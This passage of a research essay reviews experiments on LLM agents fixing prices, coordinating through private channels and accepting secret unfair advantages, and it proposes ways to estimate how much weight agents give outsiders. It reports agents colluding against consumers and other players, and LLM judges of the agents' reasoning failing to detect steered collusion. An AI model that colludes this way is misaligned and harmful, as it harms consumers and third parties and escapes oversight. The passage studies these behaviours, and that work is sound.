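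Bichler and colleagues also study a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets all the consumers. Consumers buy 1,000 units at any price p up to 0.36, and each unit costs 0.10 to make. Consumers get 1,000 × (0.36 − p) and sellers get 1,000 × (p − 0.10), so the total is 260 at every price in that range.

A total-welfare maximizer has no reason to keep the price low in this market. A cartel that values consumers' money at 90% of its own would charge the full 0.36, just like one that ignores consumers. The bargaining games with a fixed sum of money had the same problem.

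The researchers tested the model Gemini 3 Flash in this market with different set-ups. When two agents each chose a price every period after seeing both sellers' prices from the last 100 periods, they charged 0.322 on average, which left consumers with 15% of the total. When agents instead saw summaries of their own results and set a range of prices for 25 or 50 periods at a time, they charged 0.113 on average and consumers kept 95%. That difference matters a great deal to consumers but not to an agent that maximizes total welfare. Testing for concern about total welfare requires a market where customers buy less as the price rises, such as the one with two different products.

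### High prices without a successful cartel

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed small, inexpensive models from four companies in a market with four sellers. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When the price rises from the first to the second, the sellers gain 0.48 in total and consumers lose 0.66. A cartel choosing between the two prices would therefore give up its gains only if it weighted consumers' losses at least 0.73 times as heavily as its own gains, approximately. This threshold is higher than it would be with fewer sellers.

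Lee ran 20 games of 200 periods for each combination of models and measured the last 50 periods. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers used the same model. The consumer-surplus index is 1 at the Nash price and 0 at the monopoly price, so a negative number means consumers did worse than under a perfect cartel.

| Model | Average price | Profit-based collusion index | Consumer-surplus index |
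|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

The GPT-5 nano markets had the highest prices, but they look the most competitive if judged by profit alone. In 14 of the 20 games, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, where so many customers stopped buying that the higher prices reduced the sellers' profits. Consumers were 0.73 per period worse off than at the Nash price, and the sellers together were 0.07 worse off.

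Weak collusion, as defined in the first section, requires at least two colluders to gain. The GPT-5 nano sellers as a group gained nothing, yet consumers did slightly worse than under a perfect cartel. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices. A seller that understood the market and wanted to maximize the group's profit would have cut its price, so the high prices look like poor pricing rather than loyalty to the other sellers.

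The Gemini markets had a milder version of the same problem. In four of the 20 games, the price stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent had opened, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have at the Nash price. The agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Price alone can mislead in the two-seller market too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to maximize long-run profit. The agents charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that much, they earn about 48 together, barely more than the 44.6 they would earn at the Nash price. Consumer surplus falls to about 11, a third of what it would be under a perfect cartel.

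### Low prices without concern for consumers

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to consider only immediate profit, the average price was $1.05. Selfish sellers who understood the market would have charged $1.47, and a total-welfare maximizer would have charged $1.00. Consumers therefore did almost as well as they could have, apparently because the agents were bad at pursuing their own profit.

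Competent selfish agents can also lower prices. Bichler and colleagues matched Gemini 3 Flash agents with slower learning algorithms in the market with identical products. The agents took 71% to 72% of the sellers' combined profit, largely by undercutting their rivals. Consumers kept 72% to 84% of the total surplus by the end. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less on average and earned significantly more.

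Changing the information sellers receive can also lower prices, even when their goal stays the same. In the market with two different products, Bichler and colleagues' Gemini agents first saw their own and their rival's prices from the last 100 periods, and charged $1.91 on average. The researchers then hid the rival's prices, gave the agents summaries of their own results and had them set a range of prices for 50 periods at a time. The average price fell to $1.53 and consumer surplus rose from 33.7 to 66.1, although the agents were still instructed to maximize long-run profit.

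Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect with DeepSeek-R1 agents. Pairs that could see each other's past prices charged about $1.80. When one seller lost access to its rival's price history, the average price fell to $1.57. A seller that can't see price cuts can't punish them, which makes a high price harder to sustain. Consumers benefited, but nothing in the experiment made the sellers care more about them.

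### What the sellers write

The agents' written reasons don't settle the question either. Across all of Lee's markets, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their turns, compared with 23% for Gemini and 21% for Claude. Yet markets with only DeepSeek sellers were much less collusive than those with only Gemini or Claude sellers.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a more direct test with a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers compared the model's internal activity in periods that led to higher or lower profits. They used the difference to create a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal state as it wrote. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the strength and sign of this addition.

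Another language model read the sellers' reasoning and estimated how likely they were to be colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% at every steering strength. The researchers repeated the test with seven judge models and again found no significant relationship between their estimates and steering strength. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the difference between a nearly competitive market and a strongly collusive one.

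### Sellers who can talk

The sellers in these markets could coordinate only through their prices. A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes auctions in which agents could also send messages. Three LLM buyers and three LLM sellers, each told to maximize its own cumulative profit, traded for eight rounds. Messaging was optional, but sellers from every model tested used it to agree on minimum prices, and some took turns winning profitable trades.

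OpenAI's o3 model scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The models tested date from 2025, and the scores depend on o3's judgement alone. When the researchers blocked messages between sellers, some sellers agreed prices privately with a buyer instead, at the other sellers' expense.

This is clearer evidence of deliberate coordination than high prices alone, but the score measures conduct rather than harm. The buyers also weren't outsiders, because they could bargain and make their own deals. In a completed trade, the price only divides the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Total welfare falls only if high asking prices prevent worthwhile trades or send goods to buyers who value them less. An agent that didn't care about total welfare might therefore still refuse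 to fix prices in this auction, out of respect for the law or for fair dealing.

### Telling sellers not to collude

Three experiments in the two-seller market added a warning or a prohibition to the instructions, with very different results. The consumer-surplus figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from average prices using the formula above.

| Experiment | Model | Added instruction | Average price before and after | Consumer surplus before and after |
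|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Warning about monitoring | 1.73 → 1.58 | 48 → 61 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Avoid collusion | 1.67 → 1.90 | 54 → 35 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Avoid collusion | 2.31 → 1.04 | 11 → 113 |

Garra's warning helped somewhat, but six of the seven games still ended above the Nash price. With so few games, the size of the effect is uncertain.

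The small DeepSeek-R1 model raised its price when told to avoid collusion. Its collusion index still fell, from 0.44 to 0.19, because the price was too high to earn a good profit. A researcher who looked only at the index would have thought the instruction worked. Adding an encyclopedia's definition of a cartel to the prompt raised the average price to $2.07. The same kinds of prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so the smaller model's failure may reflect its abilities more than its aims.

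GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion went to the opposite extreme and charged $1.04. Avoiding collusion requires sellers to compete independently, which would lead selfish sellers to charge $1.47. The agents may have been following the textbook idea that competition drives prices down to cost. Their price was close to the one that would maximize total welfare, but so was the price charged by GPT-5-mini agents that had no such instruction and considered only immediate profit.

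The instruction closest to serving consumers was a direct order to minimize the price. Given that order, the small DeepSeek-R1 model charged $1.32 on average, even though it could have gone lower. The researchers suggest that it was implicitly reluctant to give up its profit margin. It may also be that the model misunderstood the task, since it priced badly when told to maximize profit too.

### Making collusion unprofitable

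Other interventions change what the sellers earn. Garra simulated a regulator that estimated the chance of detecting a cartel from how far prices were above the Nash price, and deducted expected damages from each seller's profit. The damages grew with the seller's accumulated overcharges. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the rule behind them. Under the same instructions, the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51.

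Garra also added a third seller that chose prices at random around $1.47. The two LLM sellers then charged $1.33 on average, below the new Nash benchmark of $1.38. The third seller gave customers another option and also made it harder for the LLM sellers to coordinate, so this experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

Fines don't always reduce collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the small DeepSeek-R1 model acted as a warden and fined the sellers, but the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. Steering the model's internal state lowered it to $1.49. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and external enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

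Fines can protect consumers, but they make it hard to tell from prices whether sellers care about consumers. Suppose a regulator fines a cartel b dollars for every dollar that consumers lose. The cartel's best price is then the same as the earlier table's price for a cartel that cares about consumers with weight b. At b = 0.5, for example, both charge $1.77. Researchers who want to know whether agents care about consumers should therefore test them without fines.

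### Telling sellers what consumers lose

Bichler et al. and Lee calculated consumer surplus after their games had finished. Lee's agents knew their costs, past prices, sales and profits, but the instructions didn't mention consumers' losses, and the agents never saw the demand formula needed to calculate them. The experiments with prohibitions and fines didn't give agents a figure for those losses either. These studies therefore can't show whether agents would lower prices if they knew how much consumers were losing.

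A one-round test with a single agent could rule out most of the other explanations. The agent sets one price for both products, so it has no rival to punish or reward. The experimenter lists several prices with the profit from each and doesn't tell the agent what to aim for. One version gives only this information. Another adds the consumer surplus at each price, as in the earlier table. In a control version, the experimenter tells the agent that buyers get the same payoff whatever the price.

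| Agent | Profits only | Consumers lose from high prices | Consumers unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent or coalition maximizer | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Agent with a weight of 0.5 on consumers | Depends on its guess about consumers | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| Total-welfare maximizer | Depends on its guess about consumers | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Agent that always chooses the lowest price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

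An agent that can't find the most profitable price would probably also fail the control, so we could learn little about its values from its other answers. The selfish agent and the coalition maximizer behave alike because the game has only one seller. Telling them apart would require a second seller whose profit the agent could raise at its own expense.

Researchers could first try the test on models with known preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes agents to have specified preferences and places them in a pricing game adapted from the GPT-4 experiment. If a model trained to value other people's payoffs still charged $1.93 after being shown what consumers would lose, either the training or the test would have failed.

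## How can an agent's concern for outsiders be put into a number?

The pricing test with one seller can show that an agent gives consumers some weight. Researchers need an estimate of that weight to compare agents or to check whether training has changed one. The simplest way to estimate it is to raise the outsider's loss until the agent changes its choice, as in the contract test for language models described earlier.

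Suppose an agent chooses between two options. Option A gives the agent and its partner 10 points each and takes h points from an outsider. Option B gives them 8 points each and takes nothing. If a is the agent's weight on its partner and b its weight on the outsider, A is worth 10 + 10a − bh to the agent and B is worth 8 + 8a. The agent prefers A as long as

2 + 2a > bh

An agent that values its partner fully (a = 1) therefore switches to B when bh reaches 4. If it switches at h = 4, its b is 1, and if it switches at h = 16, its b is 0.25. If it never switches, its b is about zero, but how precisely we know this depends on the largest loss tested. For example, an agent that still picks A when the outsider loses 100 has a b below 0.04.

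As the earlier *CoopEval* example showed, a switching point also depends on the partner's weight, so these figures are only right if a really is 1:

| Loss at which the agent switches | b if a = 1 | b if a = 0.5 | b if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| None up to 100 | Below 0.04 | Below 0.03 | Below 0.02 |

More choices between A and B can't show which column is right, because the agent and its partner always gain or lose the same amount.

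### Three lists of choices

The solution is to hold one person's payoff fixed at a time and vary the other two.

| Whose payoff stays fixed | What the agent can do | When it starts doing this |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's | Give up 2 points so that its partner gains g | When g reaches 2/a |
| The partner's | Give up 2 points to spare the outsider a loss of h | When h reaches 2/b |
| The agent's own | Take 2 points from its partner to spare the outsider a loss of h | When h reaches 2a/b |

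The first list gives a, the second gives b, and the third is a check on both. An agent with a = 1 and b = 0.25 should switch at 2 on the first list and at 8 on the other two. If it switches at 20 on the third list instead, it favours its partner more strongly when its own points aren't at stake, and no single pair of weights describes it.

The third list is also useful for agents that seem selfish. An agent with an a of 0.1 and a b of 0.01 gives up 2 points only if its partner gains at least 20 or the outsider is spared a loss of at least 200, so the first two lists will probably end before it switches. On the third list, it switches at 20, which shows that it values its partner's points ten times as much as the outsider's.

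Fixed weights also imply that the switching point changes with the stakes. If A pays the insiders 20 each and B pays them 16 each, an agent with weights of 1 and 0.25 switches at 32 instead of 16. An agent that still switches at 16 has a limit on the harm it will cause, whatever the insiders gain, so a welfare weight doesn't describe its behavior correctly.

### Where the method comes from

Before estimating someone's weights, we should check that their choices are consistent enough for weights to describe them. Andreoni and Miller (2002) did this in *Giving According to GARP* with a modified dictator game. The game varies the price of giving, which is how much the dictator gives up for each point the other person receives. If a token is worth 1 point to the dictator and 2 points to the other person, the price is half a point.

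GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, is a test for contradictions between choices. Suppose someone divides 10 tokens between themselves and another person in each of two rounds. In the first round, each token is worth 1 point if kept and 2 if given away, and they choose 8 points for themselves and 4 for the other person. In the second, each token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if given away, and they choose 4 points for themselves and 8 for the other person. In each round, they could have chosen the other round's result and had 2 tokens left to keep. If they want more points for themselves, no ranking of the outcomes can justify both choices.

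Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of their subjects chose consistently. People can therefore be generous and still have preferences that a utility function can describe.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, added a third person, so dictators chose from budgets that covered their own payoff and those of two other people. This separates the trade-off between oneself and others from the trade-off between one other person and another. The third list above measures the second trade-off.

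*Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* reports three-person dictator games of this kind. People who favoured a larger total over equality in one kind of trade-off tended to do so in the other. However, an agent's treatment of a partner who shares the gains from a deal may not predict its treatment of an outsider the deal harms, so experimenters still need to measure both weights.

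The same experiment found that people ranged from utilitarian, caring about the total, to Rawlsian, caring about whoever has least. A single fixed weight can't describe the second type. The researchers used a more flexible utility function, in which the weight on the other person's next point has the form

k × (own payoff / other person's payoff)^r

If r is zero, the weight is always k. The larger r is, the more the agent favours whoever has less. With k = 0.5 and r = 1, an outsider's next point has a weight of 0.5 if the outsider and the agent have equal payoffs, 1 if the outsider has half as much as the agent, and 0.25 if the outsider has twice as much. An estimate of b should therefore include what everyone had to begin with.

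Charness and Rabin fitted their model to 903 choices by people responding to, or deciding for, one other player. The weights on the two payoffs in their formula add up to 1, so the welfare weight is the weight on the other player's payoff divided by the weight on one's own. When the other player had less, people put a weight of about 0.42 on that player's payoff and 0.58 on their own, which gives a welfare weight of about 0.73. When the other player had more, the estimate was close to zero.

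When Charness and Rabin used a single weight for both cases, the estimate was equivalent to a welfare weight of 0.27, which describes neither case well. They also found that people gave less weight to a player who had behaved badly towards them. Only the partner can misbehave, since the outsider is passive, so an estimate of a may change during a game even if b stays the same.

These are averages across everyone in the experiments. Each person made at most eight choices, too few for individual estimates. A language model can answer thousands of times, which makes separate estimates for each model practical.

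### Allowing for inconsistent answers

An agent may pick A at a loss of 12, B at 14 and A again at 16. Charness and Rabin handled such answers with a logit model, which makes mistakes less likely when they cost the agent more. Between two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

The noise parameter β measures how consistently the agent chooses the option with higher utility. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the better option when β is very large.

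In the first example, U(A) − U(B) is 2 + 2a − bh. The table shows how often an agent with a = 1 and b = 0.25 picks A.

| Outsider's loss | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | 62% |
| 12 | 73% | 56% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 27% | 44% |
| 24 | 12% | 38% |

Each agent is equally likely to choose A or B at a loss of 16, so both have the same weights. The second agent follows them less reliably. Researchers fit the model by finding the values of a, b and β that make the observed choices most probable.

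We can estimate only how strongly the agent's choices respond to one more point for each person. Those responses are β for the agent's own points, βa for its partner's and βb for the outsider's. If the estimates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, we divide the other two by the first to get a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. If all three were twice as large, the agent's choices would be less noisy but its weights would be the same.

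Estimating β requires the agent's own payoff to vary separately from the others. Estimating a requires the same of the partner's payoff, and estimating b requires the same of the outsider's. Repeating identical choices helps to check how noisy the agent is, but it can't replace this variation.

The noisier an agent's answers are, the more of them we need to estimate b. Suppose we already know that a = 1, and an agent with b = 0.25 answers 20 times at each of seven losses (4, 8, 12, ..., 28). If β is 1 and the answers are independent, those 140 answers typically give a 95% range for b of about 0.22 to 0.28. If β is 0.25, the range is about 0.19 to 0.38.

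A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible token and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure has exactly the form of a logit model. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and a higher temperature corresponds to a lower β.

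If the model answers with a single letter and its internal scores are available, researchers can use those scores to measure how strongly it prefers A to B without asking repeatedly. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the score for the final letter depends on that reasoning, so researchers still need many samples.

Buchanan and Foster used this method to estimate twelve models' attitudes to financial risk, but didn't estimate welfare weights. The models ranked investments consistently, yet the strength of their preferences changed when an option moved to another place in the list or when the researchers added a clearly worse third option. This affected choices mainly when the model was close to indifferent. It could also affect estimates of welfare weights, because a switching point is a point of indifference. Experimenters should therefore show each option first half of the time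 and keep the number of options the same.

### Estimating weights from repeated play

Lists present one-off decisions to which nobody can respond. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts, instead estimates preferences from play in three games. Its Preference-Behavior Model combines a utility function with a description of how an agent might fail to maximize it.

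With simpler letters, and without a constant that sets the units, the utility function is

U = m × [(1 − s) × own payoff + s × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

Here m is the weight on money, and s is the share of that weight given to the partner. The weight q measures dislike of a gap between the two players' payoffs and is negative for an agent that likes gaps. The weight e applies to an environmental outcome that the players' choices affect. The values of m, e and the absolute value of q must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would have the same effect on the data as less noise.

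If q is zero, the welfare weight on the partner is s/(1 − s). A share of 0.5 means the agent values its partner's payoff as much as its own, and a share of 0 means it ignores its partner's payoff.

The second part of the model covers behaviour. An agent may discount later rounds, or on some turns consider only the current one. It may tend to repeat its last move. It may also lapse, which means picking a move at random. Each move is a whole number from 0 to 10, so the probability of any particular move is

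P(move) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one)] + ε/11

In this formula, ε is the chance of a lapse and ω is the chance that the agent looks only one round ahead. P(full) and P(one) are logit probabilities for an agent that plans to the end of the game and for one that looks only one round ahead.

Fitting both parts together accounts for the fact that an agent may contribute little because it plans badly rather than because it doesn't care about its partner. Abels and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the data may not always be enough to distinguish preferences from poor decisions.

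Each game lasts one to five rounds, and both players receive 10 tokens per round. The first is a public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk game, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their contributions fall short of a target. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

The partner is a script, and the prompt tells the model which rule the script follows, such as contributing the same amount every round or copying the model's previous move. Researchers therefore don't have to guess what the model expects its partner to do. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, varying the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's rule. They repeated 100 of these ten times each to see how consistent the models were.

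Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played the games with 24 persona profiles, which are instructions about what to value. One instruction, for example, is to care only about the model's own payoff, and another is to weigh its own and other people's payoffs equally. The models also played without a persona as a control.

### Standard choice tasks give different answers

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 standard choice tasks, most taken from experiments with people, and fitted the same utility function to the answers. One of the tasks is a longer version of the social value orientation test that van der Iest and colleagues used.

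In the control condition, all three models split the weight on money about equally between themselves and the other person in the tasks, but put nearly all of it on their own payoff in every game. The welfare weight on the other person thus fell from about 1 in the tasks to about 0 in the games. The environmental weight was also much lower in the games. Inequality had little influence in either setting.

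Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. In the final rounds alone, where there was no future to plan for, every model earned more for itself in every game than its answers to the tasks had predicted.

The other person's role may explain part of it. The recipients in the choice tasks were passive, while the partners in the games made moves of their own. Models might give less weight to someone who can look after their own interests. An outsider is passive like the recipients but appears in a game like the partners, so we can't infer from either estimate how much weight an outsider would get. The models also had to weigh several things at once in the games, and each game had only one description, so its wording could have mattered.

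Whatever the cause, we should predict how a model will treat outsiders in a game by measuring b from its choices in a similar game, not from a questionnaire about sharing.

### Do estimates from one game predict play in another?

A model fitted to one game can match its results without predicting behavior in other games. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a language model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. It might reproduce people's offers perfectly when there is $20 to divide, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5. A fitted welfare weight can fail in the same way, so researchers should test it on a game with different rules.

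Abels and colleagues fitted their model in one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. They compared its predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the preferences described in the persona. In most cases, the fitted model predicted the actual move at least as often as the perfect planner did. Fitting the model in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

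The researchers transferred the estimates of noise, planning and repetition along with the weights, so this success doesn't depend on the weights alone. But a persona's weights in one game also matched its weights in another about as closely as the intended weights did, and usually more closely than its weights from the choice tasks did. The advantage over the choice tasks was clearest for money and the environment.

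These comparisons are between personas that the researchers made very different from one another. They show that the difference between a model told to be generous and one told to be selfish persists from one game to the next, but not that a model without a persona has one stable weight. In the control condition, all three models' weight on the environment was higher in the collective-risk game than in the resource game.

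The personas also show roughly how precise the estimates are. Profiles that gave the partner none of the monetary weight produced an average s of 0.05 in the games, and profiles that gave the partner all of it produced 0.93. Smaller differences were harder to detect. Profiles with an intended m of 1/3 and 1/2 produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48, respectively.

The models may not have followed the finer points of their instructions, or the method may not have detected that they did. Some evidence supports the first explanation, since the estimated weights predicted new choices better than the intended weights did, even after the researchers refitted the noise and planning parameters. Either way, ranking two models with estimated b values of 0.3 and 0.5 would be risky without first checking that the test can tell such agents apart.

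### Can the environment stand in for an outsider?

The environmental term looks like a payoff to an outsider. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment, much as a high price in a cartel helps the other seller but harms the public.

But no person receives the environmental outcome, which the experiment measures in its own units and never adds to anyone's earnings. If the researchers used twice as many units for the same effect, the weight per unit, e, would halve for an agent with the same concern for the environment. So no value of e means that an agent counts the environment's gains as equal to its own, and the game has no total welfare that includes the environment.

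A model might also protect the environment for reasons unrelated to concern for other people. Its training text probably contains a lot of praise for doing so. I would therefore treat e as evidence that a model can give weight to a side effect, not as an estimate of b.

The method would need only a few changes to estimate b. Researchers could replace the environmental outcome with the payoff of a passive third person, in the same tokens the players earn. If m is 0.8, s is 0.5, q is 0 and the weight on the third person is 0.2, the agent puts 0.4 on itself, 0.4 on its partner and 0.2 on the outsider, so its a is 1 and its b is 0.5.

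The new weight should also be allowed to be negative. The model currently requires e to be zero or more, so an agent that wanted to hurt the outsider would look indifferent. The payoff gap needs to change too, because it compares only the two players' payoffs.

### What a coalition gains within a larger team

Welfare weights describe what an agent wants, but researchers may also want to know what a group of agents gained by working together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this in teams of LLM agents that share a task, such as dividing up software jobs or scheduling hospital patients. The team's objective is the sum of all the agents' rewards, but some members may form a coalition with its own aim.

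Nakamura and colleagues describe a member of such a coalition as maximizing

(1 − λ) × team's objective + λ × coalition's objective

If the coalition wants to maximize its own members' rewards, the agent's objective is the coalition's total plus (1 − λ) times everyone else's total. So 1 − λ corresponds to b for an agent that values its partners fully. At λ = 0, the agent maximizes the whole team's reward, and at λ = 1, it maximizes only the coalition's. Nakamura and colleagues measure results rather than estimating λ from the agents' choices.

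The measure is based on regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own move. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. Suppose two coalition members have regrets of 0 and 1, and the four other agents have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 0.5 and 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5.

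In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. As a control, they ran the same tasks without the channel. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the coalition advantage by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which is not reliable evidence that the pairs gained anything. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15.

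Another language model read the agents' messages and scored them for signs of collusion. When agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, these scores rose significantly, but the coalition advantage didn't. Across models, the two measures had no clear relationship. The coalition advantage, which is based on payoffs, is the relevant measure for questions about harm to outsiders.

An average can hide differences between models. In a follow-up with 50 paired runs, the private channel raised GPT-4.1-mini's coalition advantage by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had shown a large increase earlier, so they treat the result as exploratory.

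The coalition advantage can miss harm to outsiders because it relies on regret, which compares an agent's reward with the best it could have achieved given what everyone else did. If a coalition takes all the good jobs and the others choose the best of the remaining jobs, nobody has any regret and the coalition advantage is zero. A passive outsider has no other move, so its regret is always zero, however much it loses.

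To measure concern for outsiders, researchers could compare outsiders' payoffs in matched runs with and without the private channel. Suppose the channel raises a pair's total by 4 points and lowers an outsider's payoff by 16. If the agents value their partners' payoffs as much as their own, knew about the outsider's loss and could have avoided it, their choice implies that b, the weight they give the outsider's payoff, is at most 4/16, or 0.25.

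## Are language models responding to the payoffs or to the wording?

An experimenter who adds an outsider to a game changes the payoffs and also writes a sentence about someone who could lose points. If a language model then cooperates less, it may have weighed the outsider's loss, but it may also have reacted to the word "harm", recognized a moral test or recalled a published experiment with the same set-up. In those cases, an estimate of b, the weight the model gives the outsider's payoff, would partly measure its response to the sentence.

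Language models respond to both. Changes to the prompt changed the prices that LLM sellers charged, and the bribery experiments suggested that people respond to wording too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played prisoner's dilemmas in which researchers told them how similar their partner was to them. The models' choices changed predictably when the payoffs changed, and fitted the researchers' formal model better when the models put more effort into reasoning.

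The same model can respond to both. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models divide points between themselves and another agent 25 times per run, at varying exchange rates. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent with maximizing a utility function, GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999. But asking for multiple-choice answers instead of open ones changed the models' choices in about half of a second set of games. A model may therefore weigh payoffs consistently under each wording but give the outsider a different weight when the wording changes.

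### One secret advantage, six descriptions

Zeng and Rudzicz, whose Liar's Bar experiment appeared in the first section, also tested whether models would accept a secret advantage they were free to refuse. They offered twelve models either a private channel to a partner or private strategic advice shared with a partner. In the standard offer, they told the models that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players.

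Ten models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time, which looks like concern for the other players. The researchers then described the same two advantages in five other ways. The table shows acceptance rates (%) for three of the models, with the private channel before the slash and the advice after it.

| Description of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 |
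|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Neutral | 100 / 49 | 58 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 52 / 100 |
| No "unfair" label | 0 / 0 | 0 / 86 | 100 / 100 |
| Ethical concerns added | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties added | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Claude accepted the private channel every time when the researchers described it neutrally. Newer models behaved similarly. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time when the researchers called it unfair and 100% of the time when they described it neutrally. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that models refuse an offer when it contains enough obvious signs of harm, without weighing what the advantage would do.

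The neutral description changes the information given as well as the wording. It doesn't say that the advantage is unfair, so the model has to infer that other players might lose. None of the six descriptions gave those players' losses in points. A prosocial model could have accepted the neutral offer because it failed to infer that other players would be harmed.

Adding ethical concerns gives a cleaner comparison, because the standard offer had already disclosed the unfairness. Six of the larger models accepted the standard offer at least 98% of the time. When the researchers added ethical concerns but no penalty, none of the six accepted either advantage more than 16% of the time, even though the consequences for other players hadn't changed. The models may have taken the extra words as a sign that the experimenter wanted them to refuse.

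A model might also refuse an unfair tool because it tends to refuse optional tools in general. To check this, the researchers offered tools described as fair and available to everyone. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, so its refusals of the unfair tools are poor evidence of concern for the other players. In another control, the researchers described similar harmless tools in neutral language. Claude accepted 0% of one kind and 37% of the other. Qwen accepted none, although it had accepted every tool described as fair, so its choices evidently depended on wording even when nobody stood to lose.

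Some of the acceptances came from following the standard prompt, which told models to maximize their survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 68% for the channel and 24% for the advice. The eight models that the researchers ran themselves, rather than through a provider's service, didn't change their answers.

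The researchers also offered the models the tool ten times in a row, with increasingly strong ethical arguments. In the fourth offer, they told the models that other players' scores fall by more than 80% when someone uses the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted all ten offers, while GPT-4.1's acceptance rate gradually fell to 40%. Because the arguments came in a fixed order, we can't tell how much the 80% figure contributed to that fall.

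The models' explanations don't settle the question. GPT-4.1 described an unfair advantage in 90% of its explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5% of its explanations for refusing.

### Changing the story but not the payoffs

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, controlled the payoffs more carefully. They wrote 40 stories for each of seven games and varied the payoffs within each story. They fitted a simple formula to predict a model's choices from the payoffs in some of the stories, then used it to predict choices in another story. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of formula directly to that story.

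The table gives the average distance between the two sets of predictions. A distance of 0 means that a formula fitted to other stories makes the same predictions as one fitted to the story itself, and 1 is the largest possible distance.

| Game | What the model decides | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | A number, based on a guess about other players' numbers | 0.20 |
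| Games with a payoff table | One of two moves | 0.20 |
| Public goods game | How much to contribute | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | How to divide money, or whether to accept a division | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | How much to give a passive recipient | 0.53 |
| Trust game | How much to entrust to a partner, or to return | 0.53 |

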